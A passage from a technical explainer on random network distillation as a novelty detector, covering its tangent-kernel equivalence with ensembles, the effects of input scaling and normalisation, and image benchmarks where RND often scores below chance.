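where $\chi^2_K$ is the sum of the squares of $K$ independent standard normal variables. Its standard deviation relative to its mean is $\sqrt{2/K}$. The last two columns below give the chance that two inputs come out in the wrong order when one has an expected error 1.2 times or twice as large as the other, assuming that their errors are independent.

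| Heads | Relative standard deviation | Wrong order, ratio 1.2 | Wrong order, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 47% | 39% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 128 | 12.5% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 512 | 6% | 2% | negligible |

With one head, ranking inputs by error is little better than guessing. A single head has an 8% chance of producing an error below one hundredth of its expected value, and using eight heads reduces that chance to about one in ten million. Measuring the error again doesn't help, since the same two networks always return the same numbers. Nearby inputs have correlated errors, so an unlucky draw can leave a whole region with scores that are too low.

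The same calculation shows that half the error from $K$ heads has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separately trained networks. The extra network is needed because the sample variance relies on an estimate of the ensemble's average prediction, whereas the average RND error before squaring is known to be zero. In theory, one predictor with 128 heads is therefore equivalent to an ensemble of 129 networks. This result assumes that the heads are independent. In a real network they share learned features, so the equivalent ensemble may well be smaller.

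### A target that makes the errors posterior samples

The formula for $V$ contains two different kernels. One, $\kappa$, describes the starting error, and the other, $\Theta$, determines how training spreads corrections. If the starting error also had kernel $\Theta$, the formula would reduce to

$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

which is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with $\Theta$ as its prior kernel. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) achieved this for ensembles by adding a suitable random function to each member. Zanger and colleagues adapt the idea to RND by changing the target.

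Their construction starts by splitting $\Theta$ into a contribution from the last layer's weights and a contribution from all the earlier weights. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, and as a result the last-layer contribution equals $\kappa$. The predictor's own random start already supplies that part of the kernel. The target must supply the rest, $\Theta - \kappa$, and the procedure for building it is as follows:

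1. Draw the predictor's starting weights $\vartheta_0$ as usual and store a copy.
2. Draw a second, independent set of random weights and set those of the last layer to zero. Call the result $\psi^*$.
3. Define the target as $\tilde g(x) = \nabla u(x;\vartheta_0)\cdot\psi^*$, the dot product of $\psi^*$ with the predictor's gradient at its starting weights.
4. Train the predictor to copy $\tilde g$, which stays fixed while the predictor's weights change.

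The new target has the right kernel because $\Theta$ consists of dot products between gradients, and random weights with variance 1 reproduce those dot products on average. Although the target uses the predictor's starting weights, it is uncorrelated with the predictor's starting output because $\psi^*$ is independent of those weights and has mean zero. At infinite width, the target and the starting output are independent.

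To continue the example, let $\Theta$ be 2 at each input and 1.6 between them, which keeps the ratio at 0.8. Subtracting $\kappa$ leaves a target with variance 1 and covariance 0.7. The starting error has variance 2 and covariance 1.6, so the final error has variance $2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.64 \times 2 = 0.72$. The posterior variance is also $2 - 1.6^2/2 = 0.72$, so the two match without a factor of one half. The predictor's random start raised the ordinary RND error above the posterior variance, but here it provides a necessary part of the prior.

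The two posterior variances in the example come from different priors: 0.19 is 19% of the prior variance under $\kappa$, and 0.72 is 36% of the prior variance under $\Theta$. Both variances are exact, but the theorem is no evidence that either prior describes the task well, so D'Angelo and Henning's warning about priors still applies.

Unlike an ordinary novelty score, the modified method can produce samples from the posterior. Each head's signed error is a random deviation from the posterior mean, so adding it to a separate estimate of the mean gives a sample. If the estimated mean is 3.1 at some input and two heads have errors of −0.4 and 0.9, the samples are 2.7 and 4.0. A model with $K$ heads yields at most $K$ independent samples. An exploring agent could pick one head and act as though its sampled function were true.

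Random targets are unnecessary if only the variance is needed. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), which is also a chapter of the Delft thesis, turns the calculation into ordinary regression. For a test input known in advance, it labels each training input with the tangent-kernel value between that input and the test input. In the example, the label at $x_1$ is 1.6, and a network that starts at zero learns to return $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$ at the test input. Subtracting this from 2 gives 0.72 again, without sampling noise. To handle any test input, the method gives the network a second input that specifies the test input, but the calculation is then approximate.

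### The numerical check

Zanger and colleagues tested the equivalence on a small synthetic problem. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a standard normal distribution in three dimensions. Each label was the sum of the input's three coordinates minus twice their product. They trained 512 separate networks on the labels and one RND predictor with 512 heads. All the networks had two layers and were trained with full-batch gradient descent. They compared ensemble variance with RND error at each test input, and repeated the comparison for the Bayesian versions of both methods.

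The average squared discrepancy between the two scores fell sharply as the networks became wider. On individual test inputs, the scores became more closely correlated and closer in scale, which is a stronger result than agreement in ranking. Even if the theory held perfectly, the scores would typically differ by about 9%, because with 512 heads and 512 networks each has sampling noise of about 6%.

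The experiment is a good test of the algebra and the effect of width, but a lenient test of whether the result applies in practice, because it follows the theory's assumptions about training and has only ten training inputs, far fewer than the units in a typical hidden layer. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) explains that when a network's width is comparable to the number of training examples, its kernels behave like random matrices, and their eigenvalues differ substantially from those at infinite width. The robot controller's predictor has 256 hidden units, so a few hundred training states would put it in this range.

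### Networks of ordinary width

A constant tangent kernel rules out feature learning, in which hidden layers adapt to the data. An image classifier learns to respond to edges, textures and eventually objects, and networks trained on the same labels may learn similar features. An RND predictor instead learns features that help it copy a random function. There is little reason to expect both sets of features to represent the same inputs as similar, so feature learning could make RND's error differ from ensemble disagreement.

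A second difference appears even without feature learning. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) calculates the disagreement within ensembles of wide but finite networks. At finite width, the tangent kernel varies slightly between random starts, so the members differ in how far they carry each correction. This adds variance terms that shrink in proportion to one over the width, one of which depends on the labels.

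In the one-point example, suppose the ratio $q$ averages 0.8 but varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of their starting outputs. With a label of 1, the ensemble variance rises only from 0.20 to 0.205. With a label of 10, it rises to about 0.45. The expected RND error rises from 0.40 to 0.405 with either label, because the predictor is trained on the target's outputs and the label isn't used. The scale of the task's labels can therefore affect an ensemble's disagreement but not RND's error.

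Kobayashi and colleagues derived the extra terms for networks with one hidden layer and gave an informal argument for deeper ones. In ensembles of 100 linearised networks on subsets of two image datasets, the terms shrank at the predicted rate as the networks got wider, including in deeper networks. On a toy regression problem, the part of the variance that comes from random starting outputs varied with an input's distance from the training data, while the label-dependent part varied with its angle to the training data, so the two parts can be high for different inputs. Removing some of the noise sources made the ensembles better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a detector may be able to do better than a standard ensemble.

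Newer work makes such corrections easier to calculate. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) used a bookkeeping method from particle physics to find the first-order effects of finite width on the tangent kernel. Their results for the kernel's statistics agreed with randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. Obtaining an RND error would still require carrying the corrections through training.

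Architecture also matters. If the predictor is larger than the target, as in Römer and colleagues' failure detector, the two networks generally have different starting kernels. At infinite width, the final error is still Gaussian, and its variance is still the sum of the predictor's and target's contributions, but half of that variance no longer equals the variance of an ensemble of either network.

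### Unfinished training and changing data

The equivalence applies to a predictor trained until its error on every training input is zero. An input that appeared once in training then has the same error as one that appeared a thousand times. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why an exploration bonus keeps falling as an agent revisits a place.

The equations for training over a limited time do explain it. If the training set contains $n$ copies of a single input $x_1$, the fraction of its starting error that remains after time $t$ is

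$$\exp\big(-n\,t\,\Theta(x_1,x_1)\big).$$

Suppose $t\,\Theta(x_1,x_1) = 0.5$. Training then leaves 61% of the starting error if the input appears once in the training data, and 0.7% if it appears ten times. The error left at the rare input comes from the failed optimisation that Burda and colleagues listed. An ensemble whose members had all finished training would show no matching disagreement there.

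The theory also assumes infinitesimal training steps that use the whole dataset, whereas practical training uses random minibatches. Its third assumption, a fixed training set, fails in reinforcement learning, where the agent's choices determine what it sees next. Zanger and colleagues leave open how the equivalence changes as the data change. An RND error also describes only one input, not the states the agent might reach from there. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* adapts the comparison with a fixed random network to measure uncertainty about an agent's value function, which estimates future reward under a given policy.

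The thesis includes one practical comparison of RND with ensembles. Zanger trained on one of four small-image datasets and tested on the other three and on a distorted version of the first. Over ten runs, RND's average AUROC was 0.944, against 0.940 for an ensemble of 15 networks and 0.923 for an ensemble of three. The similar figures support the theory only weakly, because two scores can have the same AUROC but differ on individual inputs, and because the ensembles were classifiers. Zanger calls for substantial empirical work on when and why the two signals diverge. The most direct test would compare them input by input, as the synthetic experiment did, but on realistic data.

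## Calculation: how input scale and choice of features change the error

The scale and features chosen for the two networks' inputs affect the size of the error, and often the ranking of inputs too. A gripper's height can be in metres or millimetres, a pixel can run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and a camera image can go in raw or as features that another network has computed from it. The lower bound and the infinite-width formulas hold for any of these choices.

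### Why a frozen target needs scaled inputs

A network can adapt to badly scaled inputs during training. If pixel values are tiny, gradient descent can enlarge the first layer's weights until differences between images affect the output. The RND target can't adapt this way because its weights never change. Burda and colleagues therefore call input normalisation crucial for RND. They warn that without it the target's output may vary very little and carry little information about the input.

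Suppose one unit of the target computes $\max(0, x + 0.5)$. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 give outputs of 0.7 and 0.9. Dividing the inputs by 100 changes the outputs to 0.502 and 0.504. A predictor that always returns 0.503 ignores $x$, but its squared error is only 0.000001 on both scaled inputs and about as small on any new input of similar size.

To remedy this, Burda and colleagues subtract each input dimension's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They get the initial statistics by running a random agent for a short time before training. The target and predictor both receive the normalised input, but the policy does not.

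Standardising in this way means the choice of units doesn't affect the result. If a gripper's height averages 1.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, a height of 1.3 metres becomes (1.3 − 1.2)/0.05 = 2. In millimetres, the calculation is (1,300 − 1,200)/50, which is also 2.

### The linear case

For linear networks, simple algebra gives the exact effect of scale. (This calculation and the one for ReLU networks below are derivations, not reported experiments.)

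Let one head of the target be $g(x) = w^* \cdot x$ and the predictor be $u(x) = w \cdot x$, with no constant terms. All starting weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The error before squaring is $\delta \cdot x$, where $\delta = w - w^*$. Each coordinate of $\delta$ starts with variance $2\sigma^2$, so the expected squared error before training is $2\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. A lemma in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same value when there is only one target.

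A gradient step on the training input $x_i$ changes $w$ by a multiple of $x_i$. Training can therefore move $w$ only within the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Now split $\delta$ into a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it. Successful training makes the error zero at every training input, which requires the inside part to vanish. The perpendicular part stays exactly as it was at the start. If $x_\perp$ is the part of a new input perpendicular to the span, then

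$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(x)-g(x))^2\big] = 2\sigma^2\,\|x_\perp\|^2 .$$

Jeong and colleagues' formula for the RND error would give half this value, because it leaves out the predictor's random start.

Suppose a robot records its gripper's position as two horizontal coordinates and a height above the table, and the height was zero throughout training. The training inputs (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) span every position on the table, so a distant position such as (500, −200, 0) has zero error, as in the earlier straight-line example. Raising the gripper by 0.1 metres gives an expected error of $2\sigma^2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02\sigma^2$. If the robot records the same displacement as 100 millimetres, the expected error is $2\sigma^2 \times 100^2 = 20{,}000\sigma^2$, a million times larger.

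If all the inputs are rescaled together and training finishes, the errors all change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. When only some inputs are rescaled, the ranking can change. For example, a fourth input could be a motor's temperature above normal, which was also zero in training. Overheating by 5 degrees then gives an expected error of $50\sigma^2$. This is 2,500 times the raised gripper's error if height is measured in metres, but only 1/400 of it if height is measured in millimetres.

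Input scale also affects how fast training reduces the error. For a single training input $x$, the fraction of the starting error that remains is $\exp(-t\|x\|^2)$, by the earlier exponential formula. If $t = 0.05$, 95% remains for an input of length 1 and 0.7% for an input of length 10. Optimisers that rescale each weight's steps, such as Adam, would change these figures.

### ReLU networks without biases

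A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Without biases, a ReLU network has a simple scaling rule. For any positive $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Multiplying the input by $c$ therefore multiplies every hidden unit by $c$, layer after layer, and finally the output. This holds for both the target and the predictor, so with their weights held fixed

$$\big(u(cx)-g(cx)\big)^2 = c^2\,\big(u(x)-g(x)\big)^2 .$$

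Halving every value in an input quarters its error. If the networks receive raw pixel values and a photograph of an unfamiliar object has an error of 0.8, the same photograph at half the brightness has an error of 0.2. A black image has an error of zero, even if the training set contained no dark images. The familiar inputs with the highest errors may be the brightest.

Subtracting the mean moves this blind spot to the average of the training data, where the error is now zero. An image faded halfway towards that average has a quarter of its original error. Blurring also lowers contrast, so it may reduce the error for a similar reason. The average may not resemble any real input. For example, if the training data form a ring, their average is the empty centre, and the rule predicts lower errors inside the ring than on it. Jeong and colleagues found low errors in a hole like this, but their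 parameter counts imply that their default networks have biases, so the rule could be only part of the explanation.

The exact rule does not hold when the networks have biases. Suppose that, for positive $x$, the target returns $x + 0.5$ and the predictor returns $0.8x + 0.3$. The squared error is 0.16 at $x = 1$ and 0.09 at $x = 0.5$, so halving the input leaves 56% of the error instead of 25%. Normalisation layers inside the networks can also cancel the effect of scaling. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Placed after a first layer without biases, it makes the output almost identical for $x$ and $cx$. The error then no longer falls as the image gets darker, but it also cannot be used to detect a change in overall brightness.

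### What standardising hides or distorts

A feature that never varied in training has a standard deviation of zero, so standardizing it would mean dividing by zero. One fix is to drop the feature, but in the linear case this discards the kind of change that RND can detect, such as a warning light coming on for the first time. Another fix is to add a small constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.0001, a deviation of 0.01 becomes 100, which clipping reduces to 5. A warning light switching on is also clipped to 5, so it produces the same input value as sensor noise too small to matter.

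Clipping also hides differences between extreme values of other features. Deviations of 6 and 600 standard deviations both become 5, so inputs that differ only in this way produce the same error. If the training data include a few readings beyond 5 standard deviations, a reading of 600 may even count as familiar. But without clipping, a single broken sensor could dominate the score. A reading at 600 standard deviations adds 360,000 to the squared length of the input, while a hundred readings at 2 standard deviations add 400 in total. Clipping reduces the 360,000 to 25.

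Running statistics cause a different problem, because they can normalise the same raw input to different values at different times. This is a small nuisance during exploration but could be serious for a safety monitor. If a failing sensor gets stuck at an unusual value while the monitor keeps updating its statistics, the running mean moves towards that value and its normalised value gradually becomes less unusual. Freezing the statistics when training ends avoids this.

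Standardising also gives noise the same scale as useful signals. Jeong and colleagues calculate the effect for a target with the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is a length scale. Suppose $q$ of the input features are pure noise with standard deviation $s$. Two observations of the same underlying state then have an average correlation of

$$\left(1+\frac{2s^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}.$$

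With 20 noise features, $s = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the correlation between the target's outputs for two views of the same state is 0.998. Standardising the features raises $s$ to 1 and lowers the correlation to 0.00002, so training the predictor on one view hardly improves its predictions for the other. Jeong and colleagues propose a longer length scale for the noise features, but this requires knowing which features are noise.

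### Measurements of normalisation

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test. It trained agents on Super Mario Bros using only novelty bonuses and measured their exploration by the game's own reward. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with ten random seeds per setting. When the RND networks received pixel values that had only been divided by 255, the agents earned zero reward. Standardising and clipping the pixels fixed this.

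The small size of the bonus probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the baseline settings also divided the bonus by its running standard deviation, which would restore its size but not any lost information. The test changed centring, scaling and clipping together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. The paper attributes the benefit to the use of random networks, but it also found that RE3, which measures distances between the outputs of a random network, did best on the same game with pixels only divided by 255. Perhaps this is because RE3 compares the outputs directly, whereas an RND predictor can achieve a low loss by ignoring small differences between them.

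Newer work by Jeong and colleagues treats scale as part of the target's design. It replaces the target network with random cosine functions, whose outputs stay the same size however large the input is. Units still matter because they determine how quickly the target varies. With $\alpha = 1$, the target's outputs at two positions 0.1 metres apart have a correlation of 0.995, but if the robot records the positions in millimetres, the correlation is essentially zero. In November 2026, Jeong and colleagues therefore proposed standardising each dimension and setting $\alpha$ to a fraction of the median distance between data points. They tested this on 17 datasets of simulated walking robots. On 10 of them, half the median distance performed about as well as the best value found by a search, and trying one-half, one-third and one-fifth was enough to do so on all 17. They measured the agent's success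 at its task, which is only indirect evidence about novelty detection.

Rescaling the RND error afterwards can't recover information that the target has lost. Jeong and colleagues use $\log(1 + \text{error})$ because raw errors vary widely between tasks. The logarithm reduces the effect of units without removing it. With $\sigma = 1$, the raised gripper's errors of 0.02 and 20,000 become 0.02 and 9.9, so their ratio falls from 1,000,000 to about 500.

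Output normalisation may also have contributed to a failure that *Seeing Before Colliding* attributes to the simplicity of its input. The paper subtracts the running mean from the error, divides by the running standard deviation to get $z$, and uses $1 - \exp(-\max(z, 0))$ as the novelty score. If $z$ followed a standard normal distribution, the score would average 0.24, but it stayed at about 0.01 to 0.02. One possible cause is that large errors from early training kept the running mean high, so later errors fell below it and scored zero. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which novelty also stayed small. It interprets the result more cautiously because it did not measure whether novelty at individual steps was associated with safety costs.

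### Raw inputs and embeddings

An encoder is a network that turns an input into an embedding. If RND receives only the embedding, it can't distinguish two inputs that the encoder maps to the same embedding. If one of them is a training input, the other gets the same low error, even with more training or more heads.

An encoder that keeps only the position of a cup discards changes in wallpaper, which helps in predicting failures, but it also discards a person's hand reaching towards the gripper. An encoder trained on demonstrations without hands may not learn to represent them. Robot monitors that read a policy's embeddings could therefore miss the hand, although Römer and colleagues argue that anomalies in these embeddings are more indicative of failure than anomalies in raw observations.

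An encoder can also make a change harder to detect by shrinking it rather than erasing it. Under the linear formula, shrinking one kind of difference by a factor of 100 reduces the resulting error by a factor of 10,000. How much the encoder scales each kind of difference depends on what helped with its own training task. Using raw inputs avoids this loss, but the target then responds to camera noise and lighting as readily as to objects.

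Recent results suggest that an encoder's last layer is often a poor source of features for detecting novelty. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) uses RND to reward language models for unusual solutions to mathematics problems. The method takes the model's internal features at one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of its depth, gives each layer its own target and predictor, and averages the three errors. In preliminary experiments, combining several intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal than using the last layer alone, but the paper gives no figures for the difference.

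*Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) reports how the choice of layers affects detectors other than RND, built on the image-and-text model CLIP. For two versions of CLIP, even randomly chosen combinations of layers reduced a widely used error rate by more than 12 percentage points on most datasets, compared with the last layer. The gains were smaller and less stable on photographs of scenes. These results support the idea that later layers lose evidence of novelty, but they don't show how much of that evidence RND would recover.

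Information can be lost in averaging as well as in the last layer. Punjwani and Goldblum average the features over all the words of a solution, so two solutions with the same average get the same RND error. For example, a two-word solution with feature values of 1 and 3 has the same average as one with values of 2 and 2. The features also come from the model that is still training, so the same text can later produce a different embedding and a higher error even though it is not new.

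Measuring the error on the model's outputs instead of its internal features doesn't seem to help. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) compares the two using a related method that also derives novelty from a distillation error. The method worked much better with internal features and was unstable when the error was measured over the model's vocabulary.

Embeddings need scaling too. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that normalising embeddings, by dividing each by its own length, improved a rival detector that measures an embedding's distance from the training data relative to the data's spread. Averaged over the models in one comparison, the detector's error rate fell from 33.8% to 24.5%. The ReLU rule gives a reason to expect some benefit for RND as well. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce embeddings half as long as familiar ones, their errors are a quarter of what they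 would be at equal length. Normalising removes this effect, but it also makes (1, 2) and (10, 20) the same input, so RND would miss any novelty that shows only in the length.

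## Image tests: telling new pictures from familiar ones

Image datasets allow a direct test of RND as a detector. Experimenters train the predictor on one kind of picture, then check whether its error is larger on another kind. Published results disagree widely, with AUROCs for RND ranging from 0.08 to 0.97 when the familiar images are everyday photographs and the unfamiliar ones are house numbers. Much of the disagreement arises because experimenters used different familiar images for the comparison.

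### Handwritten digits

In the earliest image test, described above, Burda and colleagues mixed zeros with one other digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The zeros stood for game screens that an agent has seen many times, and the other digit for screens it has rarely seen. The error on images of the rarer digit that were left out of training fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

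The falling curve is good evidence that the error depends on how much similar data the predictor has been trained on. Memorisation can't explain the fall, because the test images were new. An exploration bonus also needs to fall as the predictor trains on more similar data.

Detecting a new kind of image requires comparing different kinds of image with one predictor, but each point on the curve comes from a different predictor tested on the same kind of image. For example, the error on new sevens might fall from 0.04 with ten training examples to 0.01 with a thousand. Those predictors could have an error of 0.5 or 0.005 on a picture of a shoe, and the curve for sevens would be the same.

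### Photographs of animals and house numbers

Ciosek and colleagues moved on to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They trained on birds, dogs, frogs and horses. The unfamiliar images were the six excluded classes and SVHN, a dataset of close-up photographs of house numbers. They compared RND with plain deep ensembles and with ensembles that used adversarial training, which adds training images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. Some of their AUROCs were:

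| Method | Networks, or target-predictor pairs | Excluded classes | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Plain ensemble | 1 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| RND | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With one pair, RND did much better than the plain ensemble, and with ten pairs it did about as well as the adversarially trained ensemble. RND also beat the ensembles in a further test with only 75 training images, few enough for the predictor to fit them almost perfectly. Detection changed little when the scale of the target's random weights was varied within about a factor of ten.

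The scores in the first column look too good. An AUROC of 1.00 means that practically every excluded image had a higher error than practically every familiar one, even though the excluded classes include cats and deer and the familiar ones include dogs and horses. House numbers look far less like the familiar animals than cats do, so they should be easier for a detector of visual novelty to pick out, but RND detected them slightly less reliably.

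### Comparing new images with training images

Raya (2020), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, found a likely explanation. The familiar images in the comparison were the ones the predictor had trained on. The results table has row labels such as "Train vs. excluded" and "Train vs. SVHN", and the released code matches them.

Whether the familiar test images were also used in training matters, because training lowers the error on those particular images. Suppose a detector is trained on dogs and horses. Two of its training images have errors of 0.01 and 0.02, two new photographs of dogs and horses have errors of 0.3 and 0.5, and two photographs of cats have errors of 0.2 and 0.4. Comparing the cats with the training images gives an AUROC of 1.00. Comparing them with the new dogs and horses gives 0.25, because the cat has the higher error in only one of the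 four pairs. The second comparison always applies to a deployed detector, since the familiar images it receives are new too.

In the infinite-width theory, a fully trained predictor has zero error on every training image and almost always some error on any other image. If the familiar images in the test are the training images, its AUROC would be 1.00 even if the unfamiliar ones were just more photographs of the same dogs and horses. The 75-image test is the most exposed to this problem because such a small training set is easy to memorise. An AUROC that stays steady as the scale of the target's weights changes is also weak evidence of reliability if it measures memorisation.

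The same comparison probably helped the ensembles less. Their scores came from the classifiers' averaged class probabilities, and a good classifier is usually as confident about a new photograph of a dog as about the ones in its training set. There is no comparable reason to expect the RND predictor to do well on the new photograph. The single-network row is also an odd comparison, because a plain "ensemble" of one has no disagreement to measure. Its score reflected only the classifier's confidence, which mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

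Raya reran the original code and reproduced the published results when training images served as the familiar examples. When held-out images of the familiar classes were used instead, the AUROC fell to 0.59. A coding mistake is unlikely to explain the drop, since the same code had reproduced the published results. (The thesis attributes the 0.59 to SVHN in one passage and to the excluded classes in another, one of which is presumably a mistake.) Raya also found that a published histogram of "unseen" data had pooled the excluded classes with held-out images of the familiar ones, so the separation it shows is partly between training and held-out images of the same animals.

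On a one-dimensional problem, it hardly mattered whether unfamiliar points were compared with training points or held-out ones. Raya trained five target-predictor pairs on 20 evenly spaced points between −5 and 0, and treated points between 0 and 5 as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.964 against training points and 0.962 against held-out ones. Twenty points cover that interval closely, so every new familiar point has a training point nearby. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so even with 50,000 training images, most new images are far from the nearest one.

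Raya's medical test went worse. The familiar images were 32-by-32-pixel patches of healthy lymph node tissue, about 89,000 of them for training, and the unfamiliar ones were patches containing tumour. The AUROC was 0.41, so healthy patches had the higher error more often than not, and reversing the score would have separated the two groups better. Adding more network pairs gave similar results. The task was hard because a patch counted as tumour if a single pixel carried that label.

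### A second check with held-out images

Cottier (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection*, a master's thesis supervised by Amos Storkey, one of the inventors of RND. Cottier repeated the comparison of error distributions with five pairs. The errors on held-out familiar images were far from those on the training images and in much the same range as those on unfamiliar images. RND was very good at recognising whether an image had been in the training set but very poor at recognising what kind of image it was.

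Cottier's benchmark then tested RND on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of unfamiliar image. The table compares RND's AUROCs with those of two simple alternatives: an ordinary classifier's confidence in its top answer, and a Gaussian model that uses only the averages and correlations of the pixel values.

| Unfamiliar images | RND | Classifier confidence | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.257 | 0.916 | 0.014 |
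| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.510 | 0.861 | 0.475 |
| LSUN (rooms, bridges and other scenes) | 0.580 | 0.902 | 0.799 |
| Textures | 0.429 | 0.885 | 0.586 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.255 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Rademacher noise | 0.986 | 0.849 | 1.000 |

RND's average is 0.503, about the same as guessing, but most individual results aren't close to 0.5. RND detected Rademacher noise almost perfectly, but it tended to rate house numbers and Gaussian noise as more familiar than the images it was trained on. Each pixel in Rademacher noise is randomly set to one of two extreme values, so these inputs have the largest magnitude the range allows. A ReLU network's error tends to grow with the magnitude of its input, which may explain the difference between the two kinds of noise, though Cottier didn't test this.

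Cottier also split the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random into five familiar and five unfamiliar, and repeated this ten times. RND's AUROC averaged 0.452 and ranged from 0.358 to 0.597, while classifier confidence averaged 0.829. Cottier concluded that RND wasn't useful for practical detection on images and left it out of the tests on larger datasets, but noted that it may still suit other uses. Exploration is an obvious candidate, because an agent loses little if every screen outside the training data earns a bonus.

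Neither thesis is a large study, and Cottier trained only one model per setting. But the problem they describe is visible in the original test's design, and their results agree with those of a conference paper that took a different approach to the question.

### Lower errors on unfamiliar and blurred images

Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, used held-out familiar images in every test and resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels. They tested four familiar datasets, each against three unfamiliar ones. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of object, and CelebA contains celebrities' faces. SVD-RND is their repaired version of RND.

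| Familiar | Unfamiliar | RND | SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.211 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.213 | 0.960 |
| LSUN | SVHN | 0.190 | 0.986 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-100 | 0.467 | 0.801 |
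| CelebA | SVHN | 0.410 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.963 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.741 | 0.964 |

Plain RND scored below chance on eight of the twelve pairs. With TinyImageNet as the familiar set, a randomly chosen image of a house number had a lower error than a randomly chosen familiar photograph 92% of the time.

TinyImageNet and LSUN were each paired with CIFAR-10 in both directions, so that each dataset in a pair served once as the familiar set. Suppose a score measures only how sharp an image is, and TinyImageNet images are sharper than CIFAR-10 images in 90% of random pairs. Its AUROC is 0.9 when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set and 0.1 when the roles are swapped. The two AUROCs add up to 1 for any score that ignores the training data, and to 2 for a perfect novelty detector. RND's add up to 1.11 for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (0.923 and 0.184) and to 1.37 for CIFAR-10 and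 LSUN. This calculation is rough because each direction needs its own predictor, but it suggests that the RND error on such images depends mostly on fixed properties of the image and only partly on the training set.

Choi and Chung's evidence points to fine detail as that property. They blurred images with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes each colour channel of an image as a weighted sum of simple patterns:

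$$d = \sum_{t=1}^{32} \sigma_t\, p_t q_t^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each pattern is one column of numbers, $p_t$, multiplied by one row, $q_t$, and its weight, $\sigma_t$, is the corresponding singular value. Setting the smallest $K$ weights to zero removes detail and keeps the broad shapes. With $K = 28$, only four of the 32 patterns remain.

Researchers trained RND on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested it on held-out ones. Blurring the held-out images reduced their average error from 5.63 to 5.19 (in units of 0.00001), and the blurred images had the lower average throughout training. The training set contained no blurred images, so the blurred images were less familiar by any sensible standard.

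Other distortions raised the error instead. When Choi and Chung added random noise at right angles to the image, with 20% of the image's length, the average error rose to 6.44. Noise of that size increases the squared length of the image by only 4%, so input size alone doesn't explain the 14% increase in error. The target's output may be harder for the predictor to copy when an image is sharper or noisier, because that output depends on detail that varies from one image to the next.

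Another experiment suggests that RND predictors learn little about what a photograph shows. Choi and Chung trained a linear classifier to name the object in a photograph using features from an early part of the predictor. It was right 42% of the time, against 37% with features from an untrained network. With features from deeper in the predictor and a larger classifier, RND did worse than the untrained network, at 57% against 66%. The predictor doesn't need to recognise a horse to copy a random function, so it isn't surprising that a horse and a deer can get similar errors.

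Other detectors have the same weakness. A detector based on an autoencoder scored 0.230 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to RND's 0.211, and Cottier's pixel model scored 0.014. SVHN's images of house numbers tend to be smooth, with little detail, and models that learn what typical photographs look like often score them as very typical.

Choi and Chung tried treating unusually low errors as suspicious too, by scoring each image on the distance between its RND error and the average error on the training set. This raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.211 to 0.411, which is still worse than guessing. Memorisation may be part of the reason, because it lowers the average training error. The low errors on SVHN's house numbers can then be closer to that average than the errors on new photographs of familiar kinds are.

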